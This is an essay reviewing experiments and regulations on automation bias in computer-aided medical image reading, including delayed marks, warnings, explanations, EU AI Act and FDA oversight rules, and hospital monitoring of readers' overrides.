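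Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, ran two experiments with 20 lay people each. Each person judged 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions, and 10% of the images contained a cancer. The aid correctly boxed 60% of the cancers and was as accurate as in the 2017 red-box experiments.

In one experiment, people either saw the boxes from the start or searched and answered first, then saw the boxes and answered again. They missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes were there from the start and 21% when they searched first. False alarms did not differ significantly.

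The benefit came mainly from cancers outside a misplaced box. One explanation is that people found these cancers in the first search, before a box could draw their eyes elsewhere. They did not find them by searching again, since they spent an average of 1.25 seconds on the first look and only 0.52 seconds on the second. Kunar suggests instead that a late box convinced people they had missed something, so they changed their answer to "yes". That answer would have been right by luck, because the box was in the wrong place and people did not have to point to the cancer. But this explanation is more complicated, and such trust should also have caused more false alarms on clean images with a box, which it did not.

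Searching first also had a drawback. When the box was on the cancer, people missed 11% of cancers if they had answered before seeing it and 6% if it was there from the start. Some of them apparently stuck to their first answer that the image was clean.

Whether searching first reduces misses overall therefore depends on how often the aid fails to box a cancer correctly. The overall miss rates of 29% and 21% could be averages over all the cancers, in which case searching first reduced misses by about 27 percentage points on cancers without a correct box. They could also be averages over the three kinds of image, in which case the reduction was about 15 points. Searching first increased misses by five points on correctly boxed cancers, so it would reduce misses overall only if the aid failed to box more than about 15% to 26% of cancers correctly. The aid in the experiment failed on 40%, but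 with a much better aid, searching first could lead to more misses.

Kunar recommends searching first as the default in all clinical settings, but one experiment with 20 lay people is too little evidence for that. The benefit may also be specific to search, since the order made no detectable difference to accuracy when people diagnosed skin conditions already in view.

Readers who know that marks are coming may also search carelessly at first. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this with 52 lay people who looked for clusters of calcium specks in 100 artificial images, with and without an aid. Eye tracking showed that people looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than when no marks were coming. Yet they found about as many of the unmarked targets as without the aid (p = 0.38), and significantly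 more of the marked ones.

The first search was therefore careless, but this did no measurable harm in that experiment. Kunar takes her own results as evidence against a safety-net problem, but she only compared searching before seeing the boxes with seeing them from the start. She had no group without an aid, so she could not tell whether the first search was less thorough than an unaided one.

### Marks on request

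In Kunar's other experiment, participants answered first and then chose whether to see the aid's boxes, which they did on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but raised false alarms on 17% of the clean images instead of 30%.

False alarms probably fell because people saw fewer of the boxes. When people did check and found a box on a clean image, they raised more false alarms than people who saw the boxes automatically. They checked 40% of images with a cancer and 35% of clean ones, which was not a significant difference, so they seem to have had little sense of when they needed help.

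These results are less reliable than those for searching first. Kunar discarded 14% of the responses as outliers, and one participant answered most images in under a fifth of a second. People who rushed through the task would also have been less likely to ask for a second look.

Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) hid the marks more thoroughly. In their two experiments, described in AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, students looked for a perfectly formed letter T among Ls and imperfect Ts. In the first, 30 students saw ordinary marks and were much less likely to find targets that the aid had missed, especially when only 10% of the images contained a target. In the second, 31 new students saw the aid's finding for a location only after clicking on it. When targets were rare, the aid produced a small but significant benefit and its misses no longer affected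 performance, but it produced no significant benefit when half the images contained a target.

Kunar points out that each experiment compared its aid with no aid, so neither compared hidden marks directly with visible ones. The students also earned points for good performance, which may have encouraged them to use the aid more than Kunar's participants did.

Marks that stay hidden until the reader clicks on a suspicious place can help the reader judge that place, but they can't lead the reader to one they have overlooked. This may be why a similar aid made no significant difference to how many calcium clusters people found in Du-Crow's 2020 experiments. Incomplete search is a common cause of misses in screening, so showing every mark after a first search seems better there.

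### Warnings and accuracy figures

Three experiments published in 2023 tested whether warnings reduce over-reliance on an aid's red boxes. Each had 40 lay people, half of whom read about the aid's benefits and half about its drawbacks. In the first experiment, the second group read a mild warning that the boxes were likely to cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The warning made no difference to misses or false alarms.

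The other two experiments used a much stronger warning. One group read that the boxes were often incorrect, that others had relied on them instead of searching properly, and that they should ignore the boxes. The other group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and that they should use them.

When half the images contained a cancer, people who read the strong warning missed fewer of the cancers outside a misplaced box and raised fewer false alarms on clean images with a box. The evidence for both differences was weak, with Bayes factors of about 2 to 1. When 10% of the images contained a cancer, the warning had no significant effect on misses, but the evidence that it reduced false alarms on clean images with a box was stronger, with a Bayes factor of nearly 9 to 1. People who read the warning did not miss significantly more of the correctly boxed cancers in either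 experiment.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the warning reduced over-reliance below its usual level. Nobody read neutral instructions, so praising the aid may have increased over-reliance in the other group. The strong version of the warning told people to ignore the aid, which no maker would put on a product. People could not fully obey it, since they still missed fewer cancers when the box was correct and raised more false alarms when it was wrong.

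An accuracy figure leaves the reader more to work out than a warning does. Someone who reads that the aid boxes 67% of cancers has to decide what this implies about a particular box, about an image without one, and about how hard to search. A strong warning avoids this by stating which mistake to avoid and what to do, but it is cruder because the advice is the same however good the aid is.

The strong warning and an accuracy figure may also affect different decisions. The warning discredited the boxes, and false alarms fell on images with a box but did not change significantly on those without one. An accuracy figure may instead make people suspicious of images without a box. If most of the extra false alarms in the 2024 experiment came from such images, that result would be consistent with the warning's benefit.

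### How certain a message should sound

An aid can also show its result in words beside the image instead of drawing a box on it. In four experiments published in 2024, 152 lay people each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 clean images. The message beside a flagged image was "Cancer Present" in two experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. Within each pair, one experiment showed no message for the remaining images and the other labelled them "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

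People relied too much on the aid even without a box to draw their attention. They raised more false alarms on flagged clean images than on unflagged ones, and generally missed more of the unflagged cancers than of the flagged ones. This gap in misses was larger with "Present" than with "Likely", and larger when every image had a message.

People missed the fewest cancers overall with the firmer wording, "Cancer Present", shown on flagged images only. False alarms did not differ between the four versions. The gap between flagged and unflagged cancers can shrink because people do better on unflagged ones or worse on flagged ones. With "Cancer Likely" on flagged images only, people missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones, which the researchers could not explain. Some of the apparent benefit of cautious wording may therefore have come from people ignoring good advice.

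Both wordings, including "likely", exaggerated the chance that a flagged image contained a cancer, since only 20 of the 110 (18%) did. The experiments therefore can't show how people would respond to an accurate message.

The case against labelling clean images is somewhat stronger. People missed more cancers overall when every image had a message, perhaps because "Cancer Absent" gives them more reason to stop searching than the lack of a flag does. But a separate group of fewer than 40 people used each of the four versions, so differences between the groups may have contributed to this result.

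### Similar cases without a verdict

An aid can also give the reader cases to compare instead of a verdict. In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), 16 orthopaedists looked for vertebral fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. After each doctor gave a first answer, the software showed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses. Two matched the doctor's answer and one had the opposite diagnosis. The doctor then gave a final answer.

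The doctors' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues call this a significant improvement and count it as one of the two positive results for protection against wrong advice, but Cabitza and colleagues report that it was not significant (p = 0.53). The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 answers, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. A test of only the changed answers, which suits this design better, still gives a p-value of about 0.2.

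Some of the improvement could also have come from looking at the X-ray twice, since no group looked again without seeing similar cases. Six of the ten specialists improved, but none of the six residents did, although the residents found the similar cases more useful.

The study can't show that similar cases protect people from wrong advice, because the software gave no advice. Withholding the verdict keeps people from following wrong advice, but they also lose the benefit of correct advice, which could be large if the aid is accurate. Similar cases also suit classification better than search, because they can't show a reader where to look.

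### Arguments for and against

An aid can also present the case for each diagnosis and leave the reader to decide. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, call this a "judicial" protocol, in contrast to an "oracular" aid that gives one answer. Ud Din and colleagues report that the ten readers in the study were more accurate with opposing arguments than with a single prediction, and that their trust better matched the aid's reliability.

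The protocol takes extra mental effort. Less experienced readers benefited less from it, possibly because they found it hard to weigh two arguments at once. This is a serious drawback, since inexperienced readers are often the easiest to mislead. Readers also became more confident, especially about complex cases.

In a much larger experiment with 628 participants, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations designed around the mistakes people are likely to make. These explanations improved people's ability to decide on their own more than one-sided explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. Better independent skills could help a reader catch an aid's mistakes, but they are not the same as rejecting a wrong mark while using the aid.

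### Images that match the aid's diagnosis

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) used an aid that suggested a diagnosis for a chest X-ray. It also showed four other X-rays that physicians had given the same diagnosis, so that the reader could check the suggestion against them. The two "factors" are that the software must retrieve the right images and that the reader must see a resemblance to the patient's X-ray. If the aid has confused one disease with another, the examples should look different from the patient's X-ray.

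The researchers tested this with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each judged 12 X-rays, three with each version of the aid. The suggested diagnosis was right for two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Physicians' accuracy | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples made no difference when the aid was wrong, although the main reason to include them was to help users catch its mistakes. When the aid was right, accuracy was 5 points higher with examples than with the diagnosis alone, but the margins of error were about 12 points either way. Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with examples, which seems to be the result for correct advice only. Weighting the results for correct and incorrect advice by how often the aid was right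 gives about 55% with examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone.

The researchers conclude that on X-rays where the aid was wrong, physicians relied on their own expertise instead. But physicians without the aid were right on only 24% of those X-rays, so this test, like the one with skin conditions, had little chance of detecting harm from bad advice.

The examples were also one-sided, since all four showed the disease the aid had suggested. Including the most similar X-ray with a different diagnosis, as the spine study did, would give readers a comparison and show them the alternative they most need to consider.

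### Redesigning the red boxes

Suppose a maker wants to improve the display from the 2024 mammogram experiment for the aid that boxed 8 of the 12 cancers. Disclosing the accuracy increased false alarms most clearly with this aid. The table lists five choices and the evidence for each.

| Choice | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Show the boxes only after the reader has searched and answered | Kunar: fewer misses, no more false alarms | Moderate for lay readers with a weak aid |
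| Then show every box automatically | Kunar: people asked for boxes on 34% of images | Moderate for lay readers |
| Replace "67%" with the chance that a box is right and an instruction to search the whole image | The 2023 experiments: fewer false alarms after a strong warning | Weak, because that warning was much harsher |
| Leave images without a box unlabelled | The 2024 message experiments: more misses when every image had a message | Weak to moderate |
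| Beside each box, show a similar cancer and a similar harmless patch | Cabitza and colleagues: 11 answers changed for the better, 5 for the worse | Very weak |

The delay suits this aid because the aid fails to box a third of the cancers correctly. The delay would be much harder to justify for the aid that boxed 10 of the 12 cancers, since that aid's 17% failure rate is close to the rate at which searching first stops reducing misses.

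The display could require a separate decision on each box before the reader moves on, so that people dismiss fewer correct boxes. Kunar similarly advises readers to consider every late mark carefully, and suggests referring some cases to another person. Separate decisions would take time, because this aid put a box on 57 of the 200 images.

The new text might read: "About one box in seven surrounds a cancer. Some cancers have no box, so search the whole image." Readers need the number in the first sentence to judge a box, and the second sentence explains how to handle the aid's misses. However, a reminder that the aid misses cancers may have led people to raise more false alarms in 2024, so the maker should test the text with and without the second sentence.

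The figure would have to change with the setting. If 6 women in 1,000 had cancer and the aid kept the same error rates, it would box 4 of the 6 cancers correctly and put a box on about 250 other images. Only about one box in 60 would surround a cancer. A radiologist who had read "one in seven" would trust the boxes far too much.

The comparison images are the only part of the redesign that gives reasons to doubt a particular box. They also have the weakest support, so the maker should add them last and test them separately.

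### How to test an explanation

The basic test of an explanation is to randomly assign readers to use the aid with or without it, keeping the marks and advice identical. If the explanation also points to a location, a third group should see a plain box there. Such tests are rare. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies and found only one that randomly assigned people to different explanations after calculating how many participants it needed.

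The test set needs plenty of wrong advice. Suppose the maker hopes an explanation will reduce the share of wrong advice that readers follow from 40% to 30%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting this drop needs about 360 decisions on wrong advice in each group. That takes 180 readers per group if each reader sees two cases with wrong advice. With 12 such cases per reader, it takes 30 readers or somewhat more, because decisions by the same reader tend to be alike.

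Ud Din and colleagues recommend testing with deliberately incorrect outputs. The system's real mistakes are better if the maker can collect enough of them, because altered advice may not match the model's heatmap, as may have happened in the Milan experiment. The mistakes should include unmarked cancers, misplaced marks, and marks on healthy tissue.

The test also has to reflect how rare targets are. Suppose an explanation reduces misses by 2 percentage points and increases false alarms by 1 point. In a set of 1,000 images where half contain a cancer, readers would find 10 more cancers and raise 5 more false alarms. With 6 cancers per 1,000 images, the same changes would produce about 80 extra false alarms for each additional cancer found. Recalculating the results from a set with added cancers is not enough, because readers would probably behave differently when cancer is rare.

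One solution is to add cases with known diagnoses to readers' ordinary work. Kunar describes research by Evans and colleagues, who did this in a clinic and found that trained readers missed 30% of the added cancers. An aid's maker could add cases that the aid gets wrong and compare readers with and without explanations, provided that the added cases could never affect a patient's care. A clinical trial could then measure the overall effect on cancers found and women recalled.

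The main outcome of a test should be the reader's decision, including where they think the target is. The maker should report misses and false alarms separately for each way the aid can be right or wrong, and decide before the test how many extra false alarms one more detected cancer is worth. Ratings of trust and clarity can help improve a prototype, but they can't replace these results.

A single test session isn't enough either. None of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed examined whether clinicians learn over time when to trust an aid, or whether they tire of its explanations and stop reading them. Repeating the test after several months of normal use would answer both questions.

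## Can a person who relies on explanations still serve as a check on the aid?

An explanation can raise a reader's average accuracy while making them worse at catching the aid's errors. A hospital may therefore need a different display depending on whether it wants readers to make the most accurate decisions or to catch the aid's mistakes. European and US rules mostly assume that a well-informed reader can do both, but the experiments give this assumption limited support.

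### Average accuracy and caught errors

If the aid is right on a share q of images, adding an explanation has this effect:

change in the reader's accuracy = q × (change when the aid is right) + (1 − q) × (change when the aid is wrong)

Xu and colleagues measured both terms in lay people judging moles. Compared with a bare prediction, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the aid was right (13.4 minus 8.6) and lowered it by 6.5 points when the aid was wrong (21.1 minus 14.6). The two effects cancel out when 4.8q = 6.5(1 − q), so q is about 58%. If the aid is right more often than that, written reasons raise average accuracy. The table repeats the calculation for the other formats.

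| Compared with a bare prediction | Aid right | Aid wrong | Break-even accuracy of the aid | Net effect at 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | +0.9 | −0.7 | 44% | +0.6 |
| Similar images | +2.3 | −2.4 | 51% | +1.5 |
| Written reasons | +4.8 | −6.5 | 58% | +2.9 |

The formats that raised average accuracy most also led people to miss the most errors by the aid. At the experiment's accuracy, the aid would be right on 1,000 of every 1,200 moles and wrong on 200. With written reasons, people would make 48 more correct decisions on the 1,000 than with a bare prediction, and 13 fewer on the 200. If people working alone would get 140 of those 200 right (70%, their accuracy across all the photographs), they would catch about 110 of the aid's errors with a bare prediction and 97 with written reasons.

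The 58% is a rough figure because the 4.8 and the 6.5 are imprecise estimates. Halving the 4.8 or doubling the 6.5 would raise the break-even point to 73%. Still, when the aid went from right to wrong, people's accuracy fell significantly more with written reasons than with a bare prediction. The calculation also assumes that both effects stay the same as q changes. Xu and colleagues could not test this, because every lay participant had an aid that was right on 10 of 12 images. People with a better aid would probably learn to follow it more closely, and its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

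The formula also treats all wrong decisions as equally bad. Most of the aid's overall benefit in this experiment came from people recognising more harmless moles, which matters less to a patient than finding a melanoma. A hospital may want to give extra weight to the aid's errors, since a flaw in the software can affect every clinic that uses it. At 83% accuracy, written reasons stop being worthwhile if letting through one of the aid's errors is more than about 3.7 times as bad as losing a correct decision elsewhere.

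A reader's ability to catch errors matters most when the aid has become less accurate and no one has noticed. Suppose an aid that is right on 83% of images overall is right on only half of those from a new scanner. On these images, written reasons would make people about 0.9 points less accurate than a bare prediction would, while still raising the hospital's average accuracy. Anyone using the break-even calculation should therefore repeat it for each group of patients and each type of equipment.

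Experts can also benefit from an aid on average and still be a poor check on it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts two experiments published a week apart in July 2026. In the British eye-tracking experiment, screening readers found far fewer of the cancers that the aid had missed. In the other, an aid brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Pesapane, who also led the Milan heatmap experiment, concludes that hospitals should evaluate the clinician and the aid as a pair. They should, but a pair can score well even if the clinician catches few of the aid's errors. The physicians who received wrong advice about chest X-rays, for example, reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time.

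### What European law asks of the reader

The European Union's AI Act treats informing the hospital and equipping the person reading the images as separate duties. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers the first. The maker of a high-risk system must give the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer, instructions that state the system's accuracy, what could foreseeably change that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable". The article does not require the maker to display an accuracy figure or a heatmap beside each image.

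Under Article 14, the maker must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. The maker must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt it will achieve much, because it requires awareness of the bias but sets no limit on it. The duty also falls on the maker, who doesn't control some causes of the bias, such as how a workplace is organised. Enforcement would be difficult too, because proving that a reader was biased means knowing what they would have decided otherwise.

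The experiments with warnings support the first of these doubts. A mild warning had no effect on lay readers. The warning that reduced their false alarms was an instruction to ignore the boxes, which goes well beyond making them aware of a bias.

The effect of bad advice is easier to prove for a group of readers than for a single decision. The British researchers measured it by giving the same readers the same mammograms with and without the aid. A technical standard could require makers to run this kind of test. Laux and Ruschemeier more modestly propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias. The standards are late. In December 2025, the Spanish AI agency, AESIA (2025), listed the one on logging, transparency and human oversight as still under development.

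These articles don't apply yet, partly because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. The rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes education and criminal justice. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its maker later changes its design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many detection aids that radiologists use today could therefore remain exempt for years.

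How the Act applies to medicine could still change. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports in *Healthcare and Life Sciences* that legislators rejected a proposal to make most of the Act inapplicable to medical devices. But another law firm, Taylor Wessing, notes that a separate proposal to revise the medical device rules would make those rules the main framework for these devices.

Most factory inspection will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. According to the 2026 amendment, software used only for quality control unrelated to safety does not perform a safety function. An aid that looks for air bubbles in chocolate bars would be an example.

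### What US regulators mean by independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software a 2016 law exempts from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria, one of which is that its maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

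A detection aid can't be exempt from regulation in this way, however well it explains its marks, because another criterion excludes software that analyses medical images. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, the agency doesn't intend to regulate a program that drafts a summary and a suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's own findings, provided that the radiologist reviews the draft, but a program that itself finds the abnormalities in the image remains a device.

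The review test still shows what the agency expects explanations to achieve. The agency recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and that the output include relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or corrupted data. It also warns against overloading clinicians with information. It does not believe clinicians can review advice properly when a decision is urgent, because they are unlikely to have time.

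The test depends on what a clinician could review, and the guidance suggests usability testing only "in some cases". Experiments show that many people don't use the explanations they are given. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a 2025 study of decision-support systems, acknowledges that it wrongly assumed participants would read every explanation in detail. The radiologists who had charts beside hand-drawn heatmaps seldom looked at the charts, and the medical students and doctors who had explanation cards left them closed for most of the aid's mistakes.

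In the guidance, automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. But when an aid fails to mark a cancer, it gives no explanation for even a diligent clinician to review.

The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts are more optimistic about explanations. In their 2024 principles, they state that information about how a device reaches its output helps people assess that output critically when making decisions about patients. This was probably true of the Siemens workers, who overruled more of the aid's errors when they had heatmaps, but it isn't reliably true in medicine. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that heatmaps and similar displays are more clearly linked to clinicians' favourable opinions than to better decisions or less automation bias.

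The principles recommend choosing the right amount of information for each audience and the right time to provide it, though, and don't require makers to show the reader every detail. A maker could follow them by giving a hospital detailed accuracy data and its radiologists only the display that had worked best in tests.

### Reasons to disclose that don't depend on the reader

Accuracy data and records of an aid's reasoning are useful even if they don't help users read images more accurately. The joint principles list administrators, payers and governing bodies among those who need information about a device, and these groups don't interpret images.

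A purchaser needs accuracy data to choose between aids. In the 2024 red-box experiment, people missed fewer cancers when the aid marked more of them, whether or not they knew the rate. A hospital without these figures might buy the worse aid, which would harm its patients however well the display was designed. The hospital also couldn't tell whether the aid was accurate enough to make a particular explanation worthwhile.

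Pesapane recalls that US hospitals adopted an earlier generation of detection aids on a large scale, with regulatory approval and insurance payments. Studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the assumed benefit. A purchaser should therefore ask how accurate readers are with the aid, as well as how accurate the aid is alone.

A hospital can also tell much more easily that something is wrong if it has a published figure to compare its own results with. Transpara's maker tells users to expect 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the elevated-risk category, but Ambinder and colleagues found about 50 per 1,000 among women with earlier surgery or biopsy clips. A hospital with 100 such examinations would expect about 17 cancers and find 5, a gap that would rarely occur by chance. It would need about 1,000 examinations to detect the smaller shortfall among other women, 136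 per 1,000 instead of 167.

The same comparison can reveal drift, a gradual or sudden change in accuracy after installation. The joint principles recommend that makers report on a device's performance throughout its life and notify users when they modify it. A radiologist who sees a few cancers a month is unlikely to notice a modest decline, but a statistician with a year of records could detect it.

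Auditing an aid requires records of what it displayed. Ambinder and colleagues could tell that the aid had marked the wrong part of the breast in seven missed cancers only because they could see where its marks were. Saved heatmaps could also help. An auditor who compared several hundred might notice that an aid often responded to a label on the film, a pattern that a radiologist reading one image at a time would easily overlook. This would work only if the heatmaps reflected the model's computation.

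Records also help establish who was responsible for a mistake. If a radiologist dismisses a mark that turns out to surround a cancer, the hospital should ask why. If the aid never marked the cancer, the hospital should ask whether the maker disclosed that the aid often misses tumours of that kind.

A patient who wants to contest a decision needs some of the same information, and first needs to know that the hospital used an aid. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 26* requires deployers to tell people when a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses helps make decisions about them. Medical devices come under the Act by a different route, so this duty generally won't cover a detection aid. Pesapane reports that women in his team's surveys were more interested in discussing the use of AI than radiologists had assumed.

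The case for withholding accuracy data from hospitals or regulators is very weak. Kunar and colleagues tested one sentence, shown just before the search to lay people who weren't choosing an aid, setting its threshold or monitoring its performance. The sentence had a small effect and left out how often the boxes were wrong, so the result could support disclosing more.

Withholding the figures from radiologists would be hard to defend too, since they share responsibility for the decision and Article 14 requires them to understand the aid's limitations. A hospital could instead teach the figures in training and keep them off the screen. The Dutch radiologists who assessed lung nodules understood the aid much better after a tutorial, although the experiment couldn't show whether this improved their decisions.

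### A second reading that is really independent

The AI Act requires a second person only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Medicine has no equivalent rule, although many European breast screening programmes already use two readers.

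The British experiment suggests that a second reader could add much less when both readers see the aid's advice. On the cancers that the aid had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the aid and 39% with it. If two readers' misses were unrelated, both would miss 8% of these cancers if neither used the aid (0.29 × 0.29), 18% if one did (0.29 × 0.61), and 37% if both did (0.61 × 0.61). The true figures would be higher, because some tumours are hard for everyone to see and the same mistakes mislead two people using the same aid.

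A reader who works without the aid can check it independently, but loses its help on the cancers that it marks correctly, and the hospital has to pay for two readings. The Swedish trial took a cheaper approach by reserving the second radiologist for examinations that the software rated as high-risk. The software's worst mistakes, missed cancers, would therefore usually be checked by only one radiologist, who would also see a reassuring score. The arrangement can evidently still work well, since screening with the software found more cancers overall, without a detectable rise in those found between screening rounds.

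A single reader can gain some independence by deciding before seeing the aid's output. Pesapane calls this the easiest protection against being swayed by someone else's answer. The best evidence for it in visual search comes from the experiment in which lay people missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the aid's boxes. For skin conditions, the order made no detectable difference to overall accuracy, but Xu and colleagues report that seeing the aid's answer first led to worse outcomes when the aid was wrong.

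Software can also act as the second reader. *Beyond the First Read* describes RADAR, a program that examines a chest X-ray after the radiologist has read it and points out areas they may have overlooked. For more than 90% of its suggestions, the overlap between the suggested area and the abnormality was at least half of the total area the two covered. Many suggestions were unnecessary, and the researchers argue that this discourages over-reliance because radiologists have to judge each one. That is possible, but frequent false alerts could equally lead radiologists to dismiss the suggestions, and the accuracy of the locations doesn't show which effect occurs.

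### Monitoring when readers overrule the aid

A hospital can look for over-reliance in its records. Article 26 requires deployers such as hospitals to monitor high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If a hospital has reason to think a system poses a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the hospital must stop using the system and inform the maker and the authorities.

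*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning human oversight, applies similar ideas to an aid for reading head CT scans. Its template includes audit logs and gives readers the authority to override the aid or stop displaying its output. It lists misleading heatmaps and poorly calibrated confidence scores as ways oversight can fail. Pesapane suggests radiologists write one line whenever they overrule the aid or it overrules them, so that after a year the department knows where its aid tends to fail.

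The share of advice that readers overrule does not, by itself, show how many of the aid's errors they catch. Suppose an aid is wrong on 10% of images. One reader overrules half of its wrong advice and 5% of its right advice, which comes to 9.5% of all advice. Another overrules 9.5% of the advice at random. Both have the same overrule rate, but the first catches half the aid's errors and the second catches fewer than one in ten.

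The hospital therefore has to compare overrides with what later happened to the patients. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, the diagnoses of the recalled women suggested that radiologists were overruling the software too often, which a log of overrides alone could not have shown.

Over-reliance is harder to detect because the log contains no disagreement between the radiologist and the aid. If the aid misses a cancer and the radiologist agrees that the image is clean, the case looks like a routine success until the woman develops symptoms. That may take a year or more, so keeping logs for only six months would be too short for a screening programme. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which in screening should mean at least until the next round.

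### Tests with known errors

A hospital can measure over-reliance much sooner by giving readers cases where it knows the answer and knows the aid's advice is wrong. Airports already add pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and Evans and colleagues added cancers to the normal work of a clinic. These tests measure whether people find targets, not necessarily whether they resist bad advice, but they show that testing can take place during ordinary work without readers knowing which cases are tests.

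Such tests are better at assessing a department than an individual. A radiologist who catches half of an aid's errors in the long run could easily catch from 6 to 14 of the 20 errors in a test. The average for ten radiologists who each judged 20 such cases would be much more precise, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points if all the decisions were independent. The hospital could then compare displays, or repeat the test after a software update.

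The test cases should come from earlier patients, because changing the advice on a current patient's scan would put that patient at risk. Staff would also have to remove the test cases before any result reached a medical record. Afterwards, they would have to tell readers which errors they had missed, since screening gives readers little other feedback.
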